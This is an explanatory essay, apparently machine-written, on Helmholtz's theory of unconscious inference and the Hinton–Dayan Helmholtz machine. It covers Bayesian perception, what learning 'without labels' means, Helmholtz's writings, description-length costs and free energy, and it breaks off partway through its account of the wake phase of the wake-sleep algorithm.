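# Helmholtz's unconscious inference and the wake-sleep Helmholtz machine: what they show about training AI perception without labels

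## Causes, images and labels: the ideas the question needs

Unconscious inference is a theory of perception that the German physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz published in 1867. It holds that people work out, without noticing, which objects probably caused the pattern of light on their retinas. A Helmholtz machine is an artificial neural network, designed more than a century later, that learns to do something similar. In *The wake-sleep algorithm for unsupervised neural networks*, Hinton, Dayan and colleagues (1995) described how to train one. One half of the network makes up images from causes, and the other half works out causes from images. The network learns without being told what any image shows. The name also fits because the quantity that training reduces has the same form as the free energy that Helmholtz introduced into physics. Hinton and colleagues called it a "curious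 coincidence" that he had also held this view of perception.

If such a machine does what Helmholtz thought people do, and does it without a teacher, then perception does not need a teacher. Whether this argument holds depends heavily on what "cause", "inference" and "without labels" mean, and all three terms are ambiguous.

### One image, many scenes

Very different scenes can produce the same image, and any theory of vision has to account for this. The brightness of a point on a matt surface is the surface's reflectance (how pale or dark it is) multiplied by the light falling on it, and the eye receives only the product. Brightness alone can't distinguish a pale surface of reflectance 0.6 under light of intensity 0.5 from a dark surface of reflectance 0.3 under light of intensity 1, because both give a brightness of 0.3.

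Adelson and Pentland (1996), in *The perception of shading and reflectance*, use a theatre workshop to show that different scenes can produce the same image. A customer brings in a picture of nine grey parallelograms, which people see at once as a striped sheet folded into a zigzag, and asks for a scene that will look the same. The painter would paint all nine shapes on flat metal for $193. The lighting designer would project nine shaped spotlights onto a blank sheet for $278. The metalworker would cut and bend plain metal into odd pieces that line up from only one viewpoint, for $155. A supervisor who gets the specialists to cooperate needs a few painted stripes and two folds, and charges $47. The zigzag wins because it is the cheapest, and the prices stand for how unusual each ingredient is.

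Adelson and Pentland admitted that they had picked the prices to make the story come out right, which leaves open the hard question of how a real visual system would get its prices. One method they suggested was to estimate how probable each kind of object is, given each kind of image. That is straightforward with a large set of images labeled with their true scenes. Learning without labels means trying to estimate these probabilities without being given the true scenes.

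### The shaded disc

A grey disc that is bright at the top and fades to dark at the bottom can be a bump or a dent. It is a bump if the light comes from above, because the upper half of a bump faces the light, and a dent if the light comes from below. People see such a disc as a bump, and they see a disc that is dark at the top as a dent. *Lighting direction and visual field modulate perceived intensity of illumination* traces this effect to experiments by Ramachandran.

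Suppose that bumps and dents are equally common, that light comes from above nine times in ten, and that shape and light direction are independent. Four combinations of shape and light are possible.

| Shape | Light | Probability | What the disc looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| bump | above | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | bright at the top |
| bump | below | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | dark at the top |
| dent | above | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | dark at the top |
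| dent | below | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | bright at the top |

Only two rows fit a disc that is bright at the top, and together they have probability 0.50. The bump accounts for 0.45 of that, so the probability of a bump is 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.9. This is Bayes' rule at work:

p(h|x) = p(h) p(x|h) / p(x)

Here x is the image, and h is the hidden (unobserved) causes, shape and light, that are meant to explain it. The prior, p(h), is the probability of the causes before seeing the image. The likelihood, p(x|h), is the probability of the image given the causes, which in this toy world is always 1 or 0. The posterior, p(h|x), is the probability of the causes after seeing the image, here 0.9 for a bump under light from above and 0.1 for a dent under light from below.

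The whole table is a generative model, p(h)p(x|h), because we can use it to produce discs by sampling a shape and a light, then shading the disc accordingly. *Inverse 3-D graphics* (Kersten, 1997) compares this to computer graphics. A graphics program, which turns a description of objects, materials and lamps into a picture, supplies the likelihood. The prior is like a set of urns from which someone draws the objects and lamps. Perception has to run the program in reverse, which is much harder because turning a scene into a picture loses information.

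Real observers' assumptions are more complicated than those in the table. Stone, Kerrigan and Porrill (2009), in *Where is the light?*, modelled a visual system that gives some weight to every possible direction of light, not just to "above" and "below". In *Effects of Specular Highlights on Perceived Surface Convexity*, the measured prior peaked almost directly overhead but was broad, about 69 degrees wide at half its height. People also don't treat bumps and dents as equally likely. In one experiment in *Directional Bias in the Perception of Cast Shadows*, a preference for convex shapes completely overrode the assumption of light from above. The toy model can reproduce this by making a disc that is dark at the top look like a bump, but only with an extreme prior in which more than nine shapes in ten are bumps.

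People see either a bump or a dent, so some rule has to turn a posterior of 0.9 for a bump into one or the other. An observer who always picks the likelier shape will be right 90% of the time. One who answers "bump" nine times in ten and "dent" the tenth will be right only 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Mamassian, Landy and Maloney (2002) used the second rule to model their own observers' responses in *Bayesian Modelling of Visual Perception*, where they point out that people and other animals often follow it.

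### Going from the image back to the causes

Applying Bayes' rule to four rows takes a few seconds, but the number of rows doubles with each added yes-or-no cause. The largest network that Hinton and colleagues trained on handwritten digits had 80 hidden units, each either on or off, which makes more than 10^24 rows to check for every image.

A recognition model is a network that avoids the sum. It takes the image and outputs a probability distribution over the hidden causes, written q(h|x), in a single pass. For the bright-topped disc, a perfect recognition model would output 0.9 for the bump. It should output the whole distribution, not just the most probable cause, but some systems don't. *Multistable Shape from Shading Emerges from Patch Diffusion* (2024) reports tests on images that fit a convex and a concave shape equally well. Over 100 random runs, the paper's own model produced both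 shapes, while Wonder3D, a system derived from the image generator Stable Diffusion, produced only one of them or something close to a flat plane.

Training a recognition model requires a measure of how wrong it is, usually in bits. By Claude Shannon's coding theorem, it takes −log₂ r bits to communicate an event of probability r. "Bump" and "dent" take 1 bit each, "light from above" takes 0.15 bits and "light from below" takes 3.32. Explaining the disc as a bump lit from above therefore takes 1.15 bits, and explaining it as a dent lit from below takes 4.32. These are the same numbers as in the workshop example, but here they follow from probabilities.

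The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence uses the same unit to measure how far one distribution is from another:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(h) log₂ [q(h) / p(h|x)]

A recognition model that outputs 0.5 for a bump and 0.5 for a dent, whatever the image, has a divergence of 0.74 bits from a true posterior of 0.9 and 0.1. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.53 bits, so the measure is not symmetric. For a recognition model that is certain of the bump, the divergence is 0.15 bits in the first direction and infinite in the second, because the model gives zero probability to a dent and the posterior gives it 0.1. The direction therefore determines how heavily overconfidence is penalized, and the two phases of the wake-sleep algorithm use opposite directions.

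### What "without labels" can mean

A label is an answer that a person or another system supplies with a training example. For example, someone might run a finger over the disc, feel that it sticks out, and label the photograph "bump". Training on such pairs is called supervised learning. *Supervised and Unsupervised Learning* (Love, 2026) gives the example of a radiology student who decides whether a mammogram shows a tumour and then hears the right answer.

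"Without labels" normally means only that nobody has attached such answers to the examples. The learner gets the photographs of discs without the words "bump" or "dent".

A stricter reader might take "without labels" to exclude any target that the learner's output has to match. Few modern systems would meet that standard, because most rely on self-supervised learning, in which the targets come from the data, such as a hidden part of an image. Love gives the example of a language model that learns to predict the next word. No teacher supplies the answers, but each next word in the text serves as the correct one, and the training algorithm is supervised. The Helmholtz machine would not meet the standard either. In its sleep phase, the generative half makes up an image from known causes and the recognition half learns to recover them. This is ordinary supervised learning, except that the targets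 come from inside the network.

An even stricter standard would allow no human choices in the data or the architecture. It is hard to see how any system could meet it, and the 1995 experiments did not. Hinton and colleagues chose the number and size of the layers and reduced the handwritten digits to 8 × 8 black-and-white grids. In a test on images of bars, they forced the weights leading to the input units to be positive, to encourage a solution that people could interpret. For the digit-recognition test, they sorted the training images by digit and gave each digit its own network. Sorting the images this way required labels even in the ordinary sense. They also trained one network on all the digits together, which is better evidence about learning without labels.

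Love argues that supervised and unsupervised learning are ends of a continuum. In the case of the disc, the word "bump" can be treated as one more feature, alongside the brightness of each pixel. A learner that puts all its weight on predicting the word is supervised, one that weights every feature equally is unsupervised, and any weighting in between is possible.

The best-known argument for learning without labels is that labels carry too little information. Hinton and Sejnowski (1999), in *Unsupervised learning*, considered a network with about 10^14 adjustable parameters that lives for about 10^9 seconds, roughly the scale of a human brain and a few decades of life. To use that capacity, the network needs about 10^5 bits of constraint per second. The label "bump" provides at most one bit, but images provide enough to constrain a network that learns to model its own input. If the brain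 uses its synapses to the full, then labels alone could not train it. The argument leaves open whether the constraint from images pushes the network towards the right causes.

### Three questions in one

To ask whether the Helmholtz machine vindicates Helmholtz is to ask three things, and a good answer to one can leave the others untouched.

The evidence on whether perception is inference includes Helmholtz's writings, which show what he was claiming, experiments on behaviour and the brain, and philosophical arguments about what should count as inference. A good fit between Bayes' rule and people's responses is weaker evidence of inference than it looks. Mamassian and colleagues could fit their observers' judgements of shaded surfaces only by letting the prior for the direction of light narrow as the contrast of the shading increased. A prior should represent what the observer assumes before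 seeing the image, so the image's contrast should not affect it.

The evidence on whether a system can learn such inference without labels comes from proofs about what training can achieve, trials of the 1995 machines and their successors, and the performance of today's label-free vision systems. There is also some evidence from people. *Experience can change the 'light-from-above' prior* (Adams, Graf and Ernst, 2004) found that people's assumption about light shifts after active experience with a scene, and that the shift carries over to a different task. The prior is therefore at least partly learned, though people who act on a scene get feedback that photographs don't provide.

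The disc example shows how much that difference could matter. In the toy world, half of all discs are bright at the top, whether light comes from above nine times in ten or one time in ten. A learner that receives only these discs could model them perfectly and still be unable to tell whether light usually comes from above. It would need another clue, such as cast shadows or the ability to touch the surface.

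A network may predict its data well with learned hidden states that match nothing a person would call a cause. Hinton and Sejnowski wrote only of a "hope" that hidden units will come to represent the natural causes of the data. The test on images of bars supports their caution. When Hinton and colleagues allowed negative weights, the network still produced the correct distribution of images, but in a much more complicated way.

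In *I Spy With My Model's Eye*, Burden, Prunty and colleagues (2025) asked several models, now old, to find the one sphere in a picture whose shading ran opposite to the rest. GPT-4o picked the correct quarter of the picture 73% of the time when the odd sphere seemed to be lit from below, and 55% when it seemed to be lit from above. People also do better when the odd sphere seems to be lit from below. GPT-4o's result looks like a prior for overhead light, but behaviour alone cannot show whether any state inside the model represents the direction of light.

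Researchers therefore also look inside networks, often with a probe, a small model that they train to read a chosen property from a network's internal activity. The results depend on how they train the probe. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) covers, among other networks, DINOv2, which learned from images without human labels. The probes had to separate figure from background in pictures of two regions divided by a curved edge. On DINOv2's activity, a probe trained on natural images reached 67.7% accuracy, and one trained on curved-edge pictures reached 94.4%. The network was the same both times, so the information was there to extract, but the probe trained on natural images mostly did not pick it up.

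## What Helmholtz wrote about unconscious inference

Helmholtz explained his theory at length three times, and the accounts differ in places. The first was in the third volume of his *Handbook of Physiological Optics*, published in 1866 and again in 1867 as part of the complete work. He gave a more popular version in lectures on vision in 1868 and returned to the subject in an 1878 address at the University of Berlin. Helmholtz had trouble with the third volume. *Hermann von Helmholtz's Empirico-Transcendentalism Reconsidered* (De Kock, 2014) describes letters to his friend Emil du Bois-Reymond that show him struggling with philosophical questions that facts alone could not settle.

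### From the nerve to the object

Helmholtz started from physiology. His teacher Johannes Müller had argued that the kind of sensation depends on which nerve is active. Light, an electric current and a blow on the eyeball all produce a sensation of light because they all excite the optic nerve. The same radiation that we see as light feels warm on the skin. A sensation is therefore an effect, and its character depends on the nervous system as well as on the object. Patton, in *Helmholtz's Physiological Psychology*, translates a passage from section 26 of the *Optics* in which Helmholtz says it is "a palpable contradiction" to want a representation that simply copies its object, because that would be an effect that does not depend on the thing it acts on.

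One sensation can also have many causes. In his 1878 address *The Facts of Perception*, Helmholtz pointed out that red light mixed with green-blue looks white, and so does yellow mixed with ultramarine. Someone who sees white cannot tell from the sensation alone which mixture produced it. The shaded disc is ambiguous in the same way, since it could be a bump or a dent.

Helmholtz's clearest example, from *Popular Lectures on Scientific Subjects*, is about touch. Someone who puts two fingers on a table and feels a grain of sand under each believes that there are two grains. If the same person then presses the fingers together with one grain between them, the sensations in the two nerves may be exactly the same as before, but the person believes that there is only one grain. People reach these different conclusions, without noticing their reasoning, because they know where their fingers are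 and that only fingers close together can touch the same grain.

Unconscious inference can also go wrong. A marble held between two crossed fingers feels like two marbles. Helmholtz's theory would explain this by the fact that the marble touches the outer sides of the fingers, and one small object could not touch both sides if the fingers were in their usual position.

Helmholtz's rule for all such cases in vision was that people believe they see whatever objects would produce the present image on the retina under normal conditions. He called conditions normal when light travels in straight lines from the object to the eye and people look in the way that gives them the clearest images, moving both eyes along the outlines of things. Mirrors, pressure on the eyeball and tired eye muscles break these conditions, but people still apply the same rule and so see an illusion.

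### Where the premises come from

Helmholtz thought that perception had the form of a syllogism, an argument that applies a general premise to a particular case. Suppose someone looks at a point two feet away and a little to the right. The major premise, which sums up past successes, is that turning the eyes this way brings an object at that spot into view. The minor premise is the feeling of turning the eyes that way now. The conclusion is that the object is at that spot. The person puts none of this into words. In 1878 Helmholtz added that people have long forgotten the experiences behind the major premise and keep only the rule they learned from them. He compared this to a native language, which adults understand without knowing when, or from which examples, they learned each word.

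Calling this an inference annoyed people. Psychologists of the day regarded judgements and logical conclusions as the mind's highest conscious operations, so an unconscious one made no sense to them. Helmholtz replied that people know many things exactly that they cannot put into words. They can recognise one face among a thousand and expect a particular voice to go with it, and a violinist knows exactly where to put a finger. He saw "only a superficial difference" between the conclusions of logicians and those of perception. People cannot help seeing what they see, but he thought they cannot help drawing conscious conclusions either. They can make an effort to collect the premises, but the conclusion then follows whether they like it or not.

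By 1878 Helmholtz had stopped using the phrase "unconscious inference". He said this was because the philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer and his followers used the same name for an idea that Helmholtz found obscure and unjustified. He kept the theory and still called these processes the real basis of all thought, though he granted that they lack the certainty and refinement of scientific reasoning.

Hatfield (2001), in *Perception as Unconscious Inference*, takes Helmholtz literally. On this reading, Helmholtz held that perception uses the same mental mechanisms as ordinary and scientific reasoning, and he explained inference as a process of association. The theory is therefore less demanding than the word "syllogism" suggests. The perceiver needs a memory of what has occurred together in the past and a new sensation that revives it, but does not need to be able to state reasons.

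Association also explains why an illusion persists when people know it is one. A stereoscope shows each eye its own flat picture, and viewers see a solid object even when they know there isn't one. Helmholtz said that they can no more forget the normal meaning of the sensation than they can forget the meaning of a word in their own language when someone uses it as a sign for something else. *Links of Consciousness, Perception, and Memory by Means of Delta Oscillations* quotes a stronger statement, that the results of unconscious judgements "can never once be elevated to the plane of conscious judgments". People usually waver between interpretations of an ambiguous image, but he thought that they could stop at will by vividly picturing one of them.

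Helmholtz thought that perceivers learn a great deal from experience, but not the law of causality, which he understood as the belief that the world is lawful and therefore comprehensible. Every induction assumes that past regularities will continue, so experience cannot prove this without already assuming it. He concluded that the law is given in advance, and that its only justification is that relying on it works.

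### Signs

If sensations are effects, they do not have to resemble their causes. Helmholtz called them signs. An image has to be like its object in some respect, as a statue has the shape of the person, but a sign only has to be the same whenever the same object acts under the same conditions. He thought this was enough to discover the laws of nature. For example, if a certain kind of berry forms red pigment and sugar as it ripens, the sensations of red and sweet will regularly go together, even though neither resembles anything in the berry.

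*Helmholtz at 200* quotes Helmholtz's summary of his theory from the *Optics*, in which sensations are "tokens for our consciousness" that our intelligence has to learn to understand.

He was less consistent about how far perception can match the world. In the *Optics*, in Patton's translation, he says that our perceptions can agree with reality only in the order of events in time. If a cup falls and then breaks, the sensations come in that order too. In the 1868 lecture he said that relations of space, number, size and equality are also common to the outer and inner worlds. In 1878 he emphasized laws, saying that we can know the lawful order of reality because our system of signs can represent it. The strict version leaves the least room for the idea that perceivers contain pictures of the world. Two perceivers could have entirely different signs and be equally right, provided that each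 one's signs were regular.

Space was the difficult case, because we seem to see directly where things are. Helmholtz borrowed the idea of "local signs" from the philosopher Hermann Lotze. The sensation of red on the left of the retina must differ somehow from the sensation of the same red on the right, because people can tell them apart. Helmholtz admitted he did not know what this difference, the local sign, was, but he thought it had no spatial meaning until people learned one.

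They learn it by moving their eyes. If three points in a scene produce sensations with the local signs a₁, a₂ and a₃, a certain eye movement replaces these with b₁, b₂ and b₃, whether the points belong to a tree or a face. Changing an object's colour or temperature depends on what the object is, but changing its position relative to the eye does not. Helmholtz proposed that people come to recognise changes of this second kind as changes in space.

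### Movement as experiment

The eye movement in this example is voluntary, which was important to Helmholtz. By moving, a person can learn that two things occur together whenever he or she chooses, while watching alone shows only that they often do. He described a child who turns a simple toy over and over for weeks, looking at it and putting it in their mouth, then throws it away after learning all its views. In 1878 Helmholtz wrote that we should think of every movement that changes how things look as an experiment to test whether we have understood how they are arranged.

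He also set two conditions for the most convincing experiments. The first was that the physical causes behind the events must not also determine the decision to move. Modern experimenters assign treatments at random to avoid the same problem. The second was that the decision must not produce the new sensations by purely mental means, as happens in dreams. A dreamer who pushes a boat off from the shore sees the surroundings shift, as a waking person would. Helmholtz conceded that nobody could strictly refute the idea that life is a dream, but he accepted a real external world as the simplest and most useful hypothesis.

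One of Helmholtz's demonstrations uses spectacles with prism lenses that make everything appear shifted to the right. People who put them on and reach for an object with their eyes shut will miss it to the right. If they then handle the object for a minute or two while watching, they can find it with their eyes shut, even with the other hand. When they take the spectacles off, they miss to the left. Helmholtz argued that vision must have adjusted to agree with touch, because if practice had only retrained the first hand, the other would still have missed. The argument is weaker than he thought, because a change in how people sense the direction of their eyes or head would also help both hands.

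Nobody tells the person in the prism spectacles where the object is, so there are no labels in the ordinary sense, but touch corrects vision much as a teacher would. Helmholtz said that people always treat touch as decisive when it disagrees with sight. When he explained vision in the 1868 lecture, he assumed that touch had already supplied a more or less complete idea of space, on the grounds that people born blind have one. By contrast, the machine that Hinton and colleagues built in 1995 had only images to learn from.

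### The dispute with Hering

Many physiologists thought that Helmholtz gave experience far too much credit. His main opponent was the physiologist Ewald Hering, a nativist, who held that the ability to see things arranged in space is inborn. Helmholtz held that people learn at least part of it, a position historians call empirism. The two mostly agreed about the observations but explained them differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hermann von Helmholtz* gives the example of the horopter, the set of points that look equally distant while the eyes are fixed on one point. Both men accepted that these points seem to lie on a straight line but actually lie on a curve. Hering explained this by an inborn disposition, and Helmholtz by adjustments that the brain learns to make between the two eyes' images.

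Helmholtz's best experimental argument concerned shininess. If a surface is white in one eye's picture and black in the other's, it looks polished in a stereoscope rather than grey. He reasoned that a polished surface can reflect light into one eye but not the other, so unequal brightness in the two eyes normally means a shiny object. The effect persists when an electric spark lights the pictures for only an instant, so it cannot come from seeing them alternately. If the nerves had already merged the two signals into one sensation, the surface would have looked grey, so he concluded that a mental act combines them.

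The experiment is good evidence against early merging but weaker evidence for learning, because an inborn mechanism could also receive both signals and compare them. Helmholtz's other arguments bear more directly on learning. He cited people blind from birth who gained their sight through surgery and could not tell a circle from a square by eye until they had touched them. He also complained that each nativist mechanism explained one phenomenon but failed on the next, so nativists had to add that experience can overrule it. He argued that if experience ultimately determines what we perceive, it would do so more easily without an inborn sensation to overcome.

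Hering reasonably answered that infants' poor vision does not rule out inborn depth perception, which could mature after birth, as the ability to run does. He also stressed that the eyes and brain adjust automatically, as the heart does. This is a weaker objection to Helmholtz, who agreed that seeing is automatic but thought that learning could make it so, as it does with a native language.

Newborn animals were harder for Helmholtz to explain. A chick pecks at grain almost as soon as it hatches, and a calf soon finds the udder. He suggested that the calf might be following a smell, and that the chick pecks inside the shell and at first hits grains by chance. He also thought that simpler animals have less to learn and so learn it faster. These were only guesses, and he said the subject urgently needed careful investigation. To separate learning from maturation, someone would have to control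 what a young animal sees.

By 1878 the gap between Helmholtz and Hering had narrowed somewhat. Helmholtz allowed that inborn arrangements might make the first learning easier, and that neighbouring places on the retina have similar local signs from the start. They still disagreed on the larger philosophical question of how we know real objects. Hering thought perception gives us direct access to them, while Helmholtz thought we have to construct our knowledge of them from signs.

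### Was Helmholtz a Bayesian?

Modern writers often treat Helmholtz as a Bayesian. *The Predictive Processing Paradigm Has Roots in Kant* lists several of them, including Alan Yuille and Daniel Kersten, who described vision as an inverse inference problem "in the spirit of Helmholtz". A 2026 article on psychosis, *Frontal–striatal–thalamic circuit dysfunction and inferential processing between internal representations and external events*, offers Bayes' theorem as the mathematical form of inferential processes like those Helmholtz described. But in his 2008 paper *Was Helmholtz a Bayesian?*, the vision scientist Gerald Westheimer found only a tenuous connection.

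The texts mostly support Westheimer. Helmholtz gave no probabilities for causes and no formula for combining them with evidence. His rule says that people see whatever would normally produce the image, so they see the disc that is bright at the top as a bump, because light normally comes from above. The word "normally" acts as a prior, but it allows only two values, normal and abnormal. The rule cannot give a bump a probability of 0.9, and it cannot say how the answer should change if light came from below four times in ten. Where several causes would be normal, he predicted that perception would waver between them, but he did not suggest that people should spend longer on the more probable one.

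He gave no learning rule either. He came closest in 1878, when he remarked that memory strengthens the traces of perceptions that recur regularly and loses those that vary by accident. A modeller could turn this principle into a formula, but many formulas would fit it.

There are two better pieces of evidence for the Bayesian reading. First, Helmholtz wrote that when no normal situation could produce an image, people settle on the nearest match and more readily ignore the parts of the sensation that they perceive imperfectly. A Bayesian would also give less weight to less reliable evidence.

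The other is a passage about looking at stereoscopic drawings of complicated crystals. At first his eyes kept drifting apart and he could not make sense of the lines. Then he suddenly saw the shape, and from then on his eyes followed the outlines easily. He explained that anyone who knows an object's shape can work out how it would look from any position, and therefore what to expect from each eye movement. People "retranslate" their idea of the object into sensations, and when the sensations arrive as expected, they become convinced the idea is correct.

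This is very close to a generative model, since it goes from the cause to the image it would produce and compares that image with what the eyes receive, but it does not include probability. *Predictions not commands*, a paper on movement and the brain, argues from Helmholtz's rule that the brain must "therefore" contain a generative model. The rule alone does not establish that, but the crystal passage shows that Helmholtz had something like one in mind.

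Helmholtz had predecessors, so the same paper gives him too much credit by calling him the first to propose that the brain represents the causes of its images and has to infer them. Hatfield traces the idea of unnoticed judgements in vision back to Ptolemy in the second century. Around 1030, Alhazen held that people judge an object's size by combining its visual angle with its distance, so quickly and habitually that they do not notice. Helmholtz himself named Molyneux, Locke and Jurin as earlier supporters of the empirical theory, and *Helmholtz at 200* notes that he claimed little novelty.

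### How the machine got his name

Two papers from 1995 gave the machine its name, and they credit Helmholtz differently. *The Helmholtz Machine*, by Dayan, Hinton and colleagues, presents itself as a continuation of his work. *The Predictive Processing Paradigm Has Roots in Kant* quotes this line from it: "Following Helmholtz, we view the human perceptual system as a statistical inference engine". The engine infers the probable causes of sensory input. The paper takes the ideas of inference and causes from Helmholtz and adds "statistical" and "probable".

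"The Wake-Sleep Algorithm for Unsupervised Neural Networks", published in *Science*, starts from physics and treats Helmholtz's belief that perception uses generative models as a "curious coincidence". The free energy that training reduces combines the costs of alternative explanations of an image in the same way that a physical system's Helmholtz free energy combines the energies of its possible states. The paper uses the name "Helmholtz machine" for any neural network that fits a generative model to data by minimising this quantity. By that definition, a Helmholtz machine does not have to do everything Helmholtz thought perceivers do, such as move.

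The *Science* paper's more modest claim fits his writings better, because the crystal passage supports "generative models" and nothing in the three accounts supports "statistical". To ask whether the machine does what Helmholtz described, we need to compare it with what he actually claimed about perception:

1. **Inference from effect to cause.** Sensations are effects on the nervous system, and perceiving means forming an idea of the objects that caused them.
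2. **Premises learned from experience.** People learn which objects go with which sensations. The belief that the world is lawful comes before any experience.
3. **The same kind of process as ordinary induction.** Perception extends past regularities to a new case, as conscious reasoning does, but without words.
4. **Testing by action.** People find out what their sensations mean by moving and checking whether the result is what they expected.
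5. **Signs and not copies.** Sensations need not resemble their causes. They only have to correspond to them in a regular way.
6. **Unconscious and resistant to knowledge.** People are not aware of making the inference, and an illusion persists even when they know that it is one.

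## How the wake-sleep algorithm trains a Helmholtz machine

Helmholtz held that people learn the premises of perception from experience, but he gave no rule for how they learn them. The Helmholtz machine has such a rule, the wake-sleep algorithm, which Hinton and colleagues published in 1995. A network of three units is enough to show how every part of the algorithm works.

### Shared units, separate weights

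The machine is a stack of layers of simple units. The bottom layer holds the image, with one unit per pixel, and the layers above it hold the hidden causes. Every unit is either on (1) or off (0), and its state is partly a matter of chance. Unit v adds up the signals that reach it and comes on with probability

Prob(s_v = 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b_v − Σ_u s_u w_uv))

Here s_u is the state of a unit u that sends signals to v, and w_uv is the weight on the connection between them. The bias b_v sets how readily v comes on when it receives no signals. A total input of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, an input of 1 gives 0.731 and an input of 5 gives 0.993. The probability never reaches 0 or 1, so no unit is completely predictable.

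Two separate sets of connections join each pair of neighbouring layers. Recognition weights carry signals up from the image, and generative weights carry signals down towards it. Both directions use the same units and equation. Hinton and colleagues trained a single network on all ten digits, with 64 pixel units below hidden layers of 32, 32 and 16 units, which makes 3,584 connections in each direction.

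Running the network downwards produces an image from the generative model p(h)p(x|h). Each unit in the top layer turns on with a probability set by its bias alone, because there is no layer above it. The states of the top units set the probabilities for the next layer, and so on down to the pixels. Units in the same layer are sampled independently given the states of the layer above, but one unit higher up can switch on many pixels together. Frey, Dayan and Hinton (1997), in *A simple algorithm that discovers efficient perceptual codes*, note that the top units are uncorrelated and that the correlations become more complicated in each layer below.

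Running the network upwards from an image x produces hidden states h, with probabilities given by the recognition model q(h|x). The same image can produce different hidden states on different runs. Given the states in the layer below, each unit turns on independently of the others in its layer, which makes the layer's distribution factorial. The 16 units of the top layer therefore need only 16 probabilities, while an unrestricted distribution over their joint states would need 2^16 − 1, or 65,535. However, a factorial distribution cannot represent the belief that exactly one of two causes is present while leaving it uncertain which one.

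### The cost of describing an image

A learner without labels needs another measure of success. *Autoencoders, Minimum Description Length and Helmholtz Free Energy* (Hinton and Zemel, 1994) uses one from data compression. Under Jorma Rissanen's minimum description length principle, the best model of some data is the one that lets a sender transmit the data in the fewest bits.

Imagine a sender and a receiver who both have the generative weights. The sender runs an image up through the recognition weights, transmits the resulting hidden states from the top layer down, and finally transmits the pixels. At each step the receiver can use the states that have already arrived to work out how likely each unit in the next layer is to be on. If that probability is p, then by Shannon's coding theorem the state s of the unit costs

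C(s) = −s log₂ p − (1 − s) log₂ (1 − p)

States that the generative model predicts well are cheap, and surprises are expensive. The total for a particular set of hidden states h and an image x is

C(h,x) = −log₂ p(h) − log₂ p(x|h) = −log₂ p(h,x)

The game only provides a score, so no message is actually sent. The score favors hidden states that take few bits to describe and also make the image predictable, and these two aims can conflict. Hinton and Zemel trained a network on 200 small pictures of smooth curves. Its hidden units formed four groups of six, with one unit on in each group. Describing a new picture took about 7 bits for the hidden code and 18 bits for the remaining errors, or 25 in total. A network that put all 24 units in one group, with only one unit on at a time, needed only 4 bits for the code but 36 for the errors, or 40 in total. The four-group code also reflected how the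 pictures had been made, since each group had come to represent the height of one segment of the curve.

The score needs one correction. Choosing hidden states at random wastes fewer bits than it seems to, even though the sender will sometimes pick a longer description when a shorter one exists. Frey and colleagues show this using a network with one hidden unit and two pixels. Describing the image (1,0) takes 4 bits whether the hidden unit is on or off. But the image makes up one eighth of the data, so an ideal code would need only 3 bits for it.

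The sender can recover the missing bit by using the free choice to carry part of another message, a string of random-looking binary digits. The sender sets the hidden unit to the next digit of the string instead of tossing a coin. The receiver decodes the image, runs the recognition model on it, finds that both states of the hidden unit were equally likely, and reads the digit from the state the sender chose. The 4 bits have delivered the image and one bit of the other message, so the image itself accounts for only 3 of them.

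In general, the sender gets back as many bits as the random choice used up, which is the entropy of the recognition distribution, H(q) = −Σ_h q(h|x) log₂ q(h|x). The net cost of an image is therefore

F(x) = Σ_h q(h|x) C(h,x) − H(q)

For the scheme to work, the receiver must also have the recognition weights. Hinton and Zemel's receiver gets them by waiting until all the images have arrived and then running the sender's learning algorithm on them. Their score leaves out the bits needed to send the generative weights, as does the score Hinton and colleagues used. This is reasonable when those bits are spread over a very large number of images, but it means the score does not penalize a needlessly complicated network.

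### The same cost as free energy

A little algebra turns this cost into a statement about probabilities. Writing out the entropy and the cost of each description gives

F(x) = Σ_h q(h|x) log₂ [q(h|x) / p(h,x)]

The joint probability p(h,x) equals p(x) p(h|x), the probability of the image times the posterior probability of the causes. Since p(x) does not depend on h, it comes out of the sum:

F(x) = −log₂ p(x) + KL(q(h|x) ‖ p(h|x))

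The first term measures how surprising the image is under the generative model, and the second is the divergence of the recognition model from the true posterior. A divergence is never negative, so F(x) is at least as large as the surprise, and equals it only when the recognition model matches the posterior exactly. Training can lower F(x) by making real images more probable under the generative model or by bringing the recognition model and the posterior closer together.

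Physicists use the same formula. A physical system that moves among states of different energies has a Helmholtz free energy, equal to its average energy minus its temperature times its entropy. If the energy of the hidden states h is defined as −log p(h,x) and the temperature is 1, then F is the free energy. At thermal equilibrium, a system follows the Boltzmann distribution, occupying each state with a probability proportional to exp(−E/T), where E is the state's energy and T the temperature. With this energy and temperature, the Boltzmann distribution is the posterior p(h|x), which is also the best choice of q. *A Tutorial on Helmholtz Machines* (Kirby, 2006) acknowledges that anyone can define an "energy" to fit a set of probabilities in this way, and that doing so gives access to the theorems of statistical physics.

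With many hidden units, the posterior p(h|x) is impractical to compute exactly, because it requires dividing p(h,x) by p(x), which is a sum over all 2^n combinations of the machine's n hidden units.

Estimating the free energy requires no such sum, because the free energy is an average, over hidden states drawn from the recognition model, of log₂ q(h|x) − log₂ p(h,x). For each draw, one pass up the network and one pass down give both terms. Frey and colleagues estimated the free energy of their networks during training by averaging over 1,000 upward passes.

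### Two halves that train each other

Frey and colleagues explain the idea behind the algorithm with a graphics program. If a program could pick sensible scenes at random and draw them, each picture would come with the scene that produced it, so the program could supply as many examples as a vision network needs for training. Likewise, a good vision network could attach a scene to every real photograph, and these pairs could train a graphics program. But at the start of learning, neither the graphics program nor the vision network exists.

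The wake-sleep algorithm starts with a bad recognition model and a bad generative model and lets each train the other. Frey and colleagues call this a "leap of faith". Their intuition is that this keeps making the generative model's fantasies more like the real images, though they add that this is only approximately right.

**The wake phase** trains the generative weights on real images.

1. A real image sets the states of the pixel units.
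2. The recognition weights give every unit in the first hidden layer a probability, and each unit comes on or stays off at random accordingly. The states of that layer then do the same for the next, up to the top.
3. For every unit j, the generative weights give the probability p_j that it would be on, given the states in the layer above it.
4. Each generative weight, from a unit k to a unit j in the layer below, changes by

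Δw_kj = ε s_k (s_j − p_j)

The learning rate ε is a small number that sets the step size. If unit j was on but the generative weights gave it a low probability, the weights to it from all the active units above go up. If j was off but the generative weights gave it a high probability, those weights go down. The biases follow the same rule with s_k set to 1.

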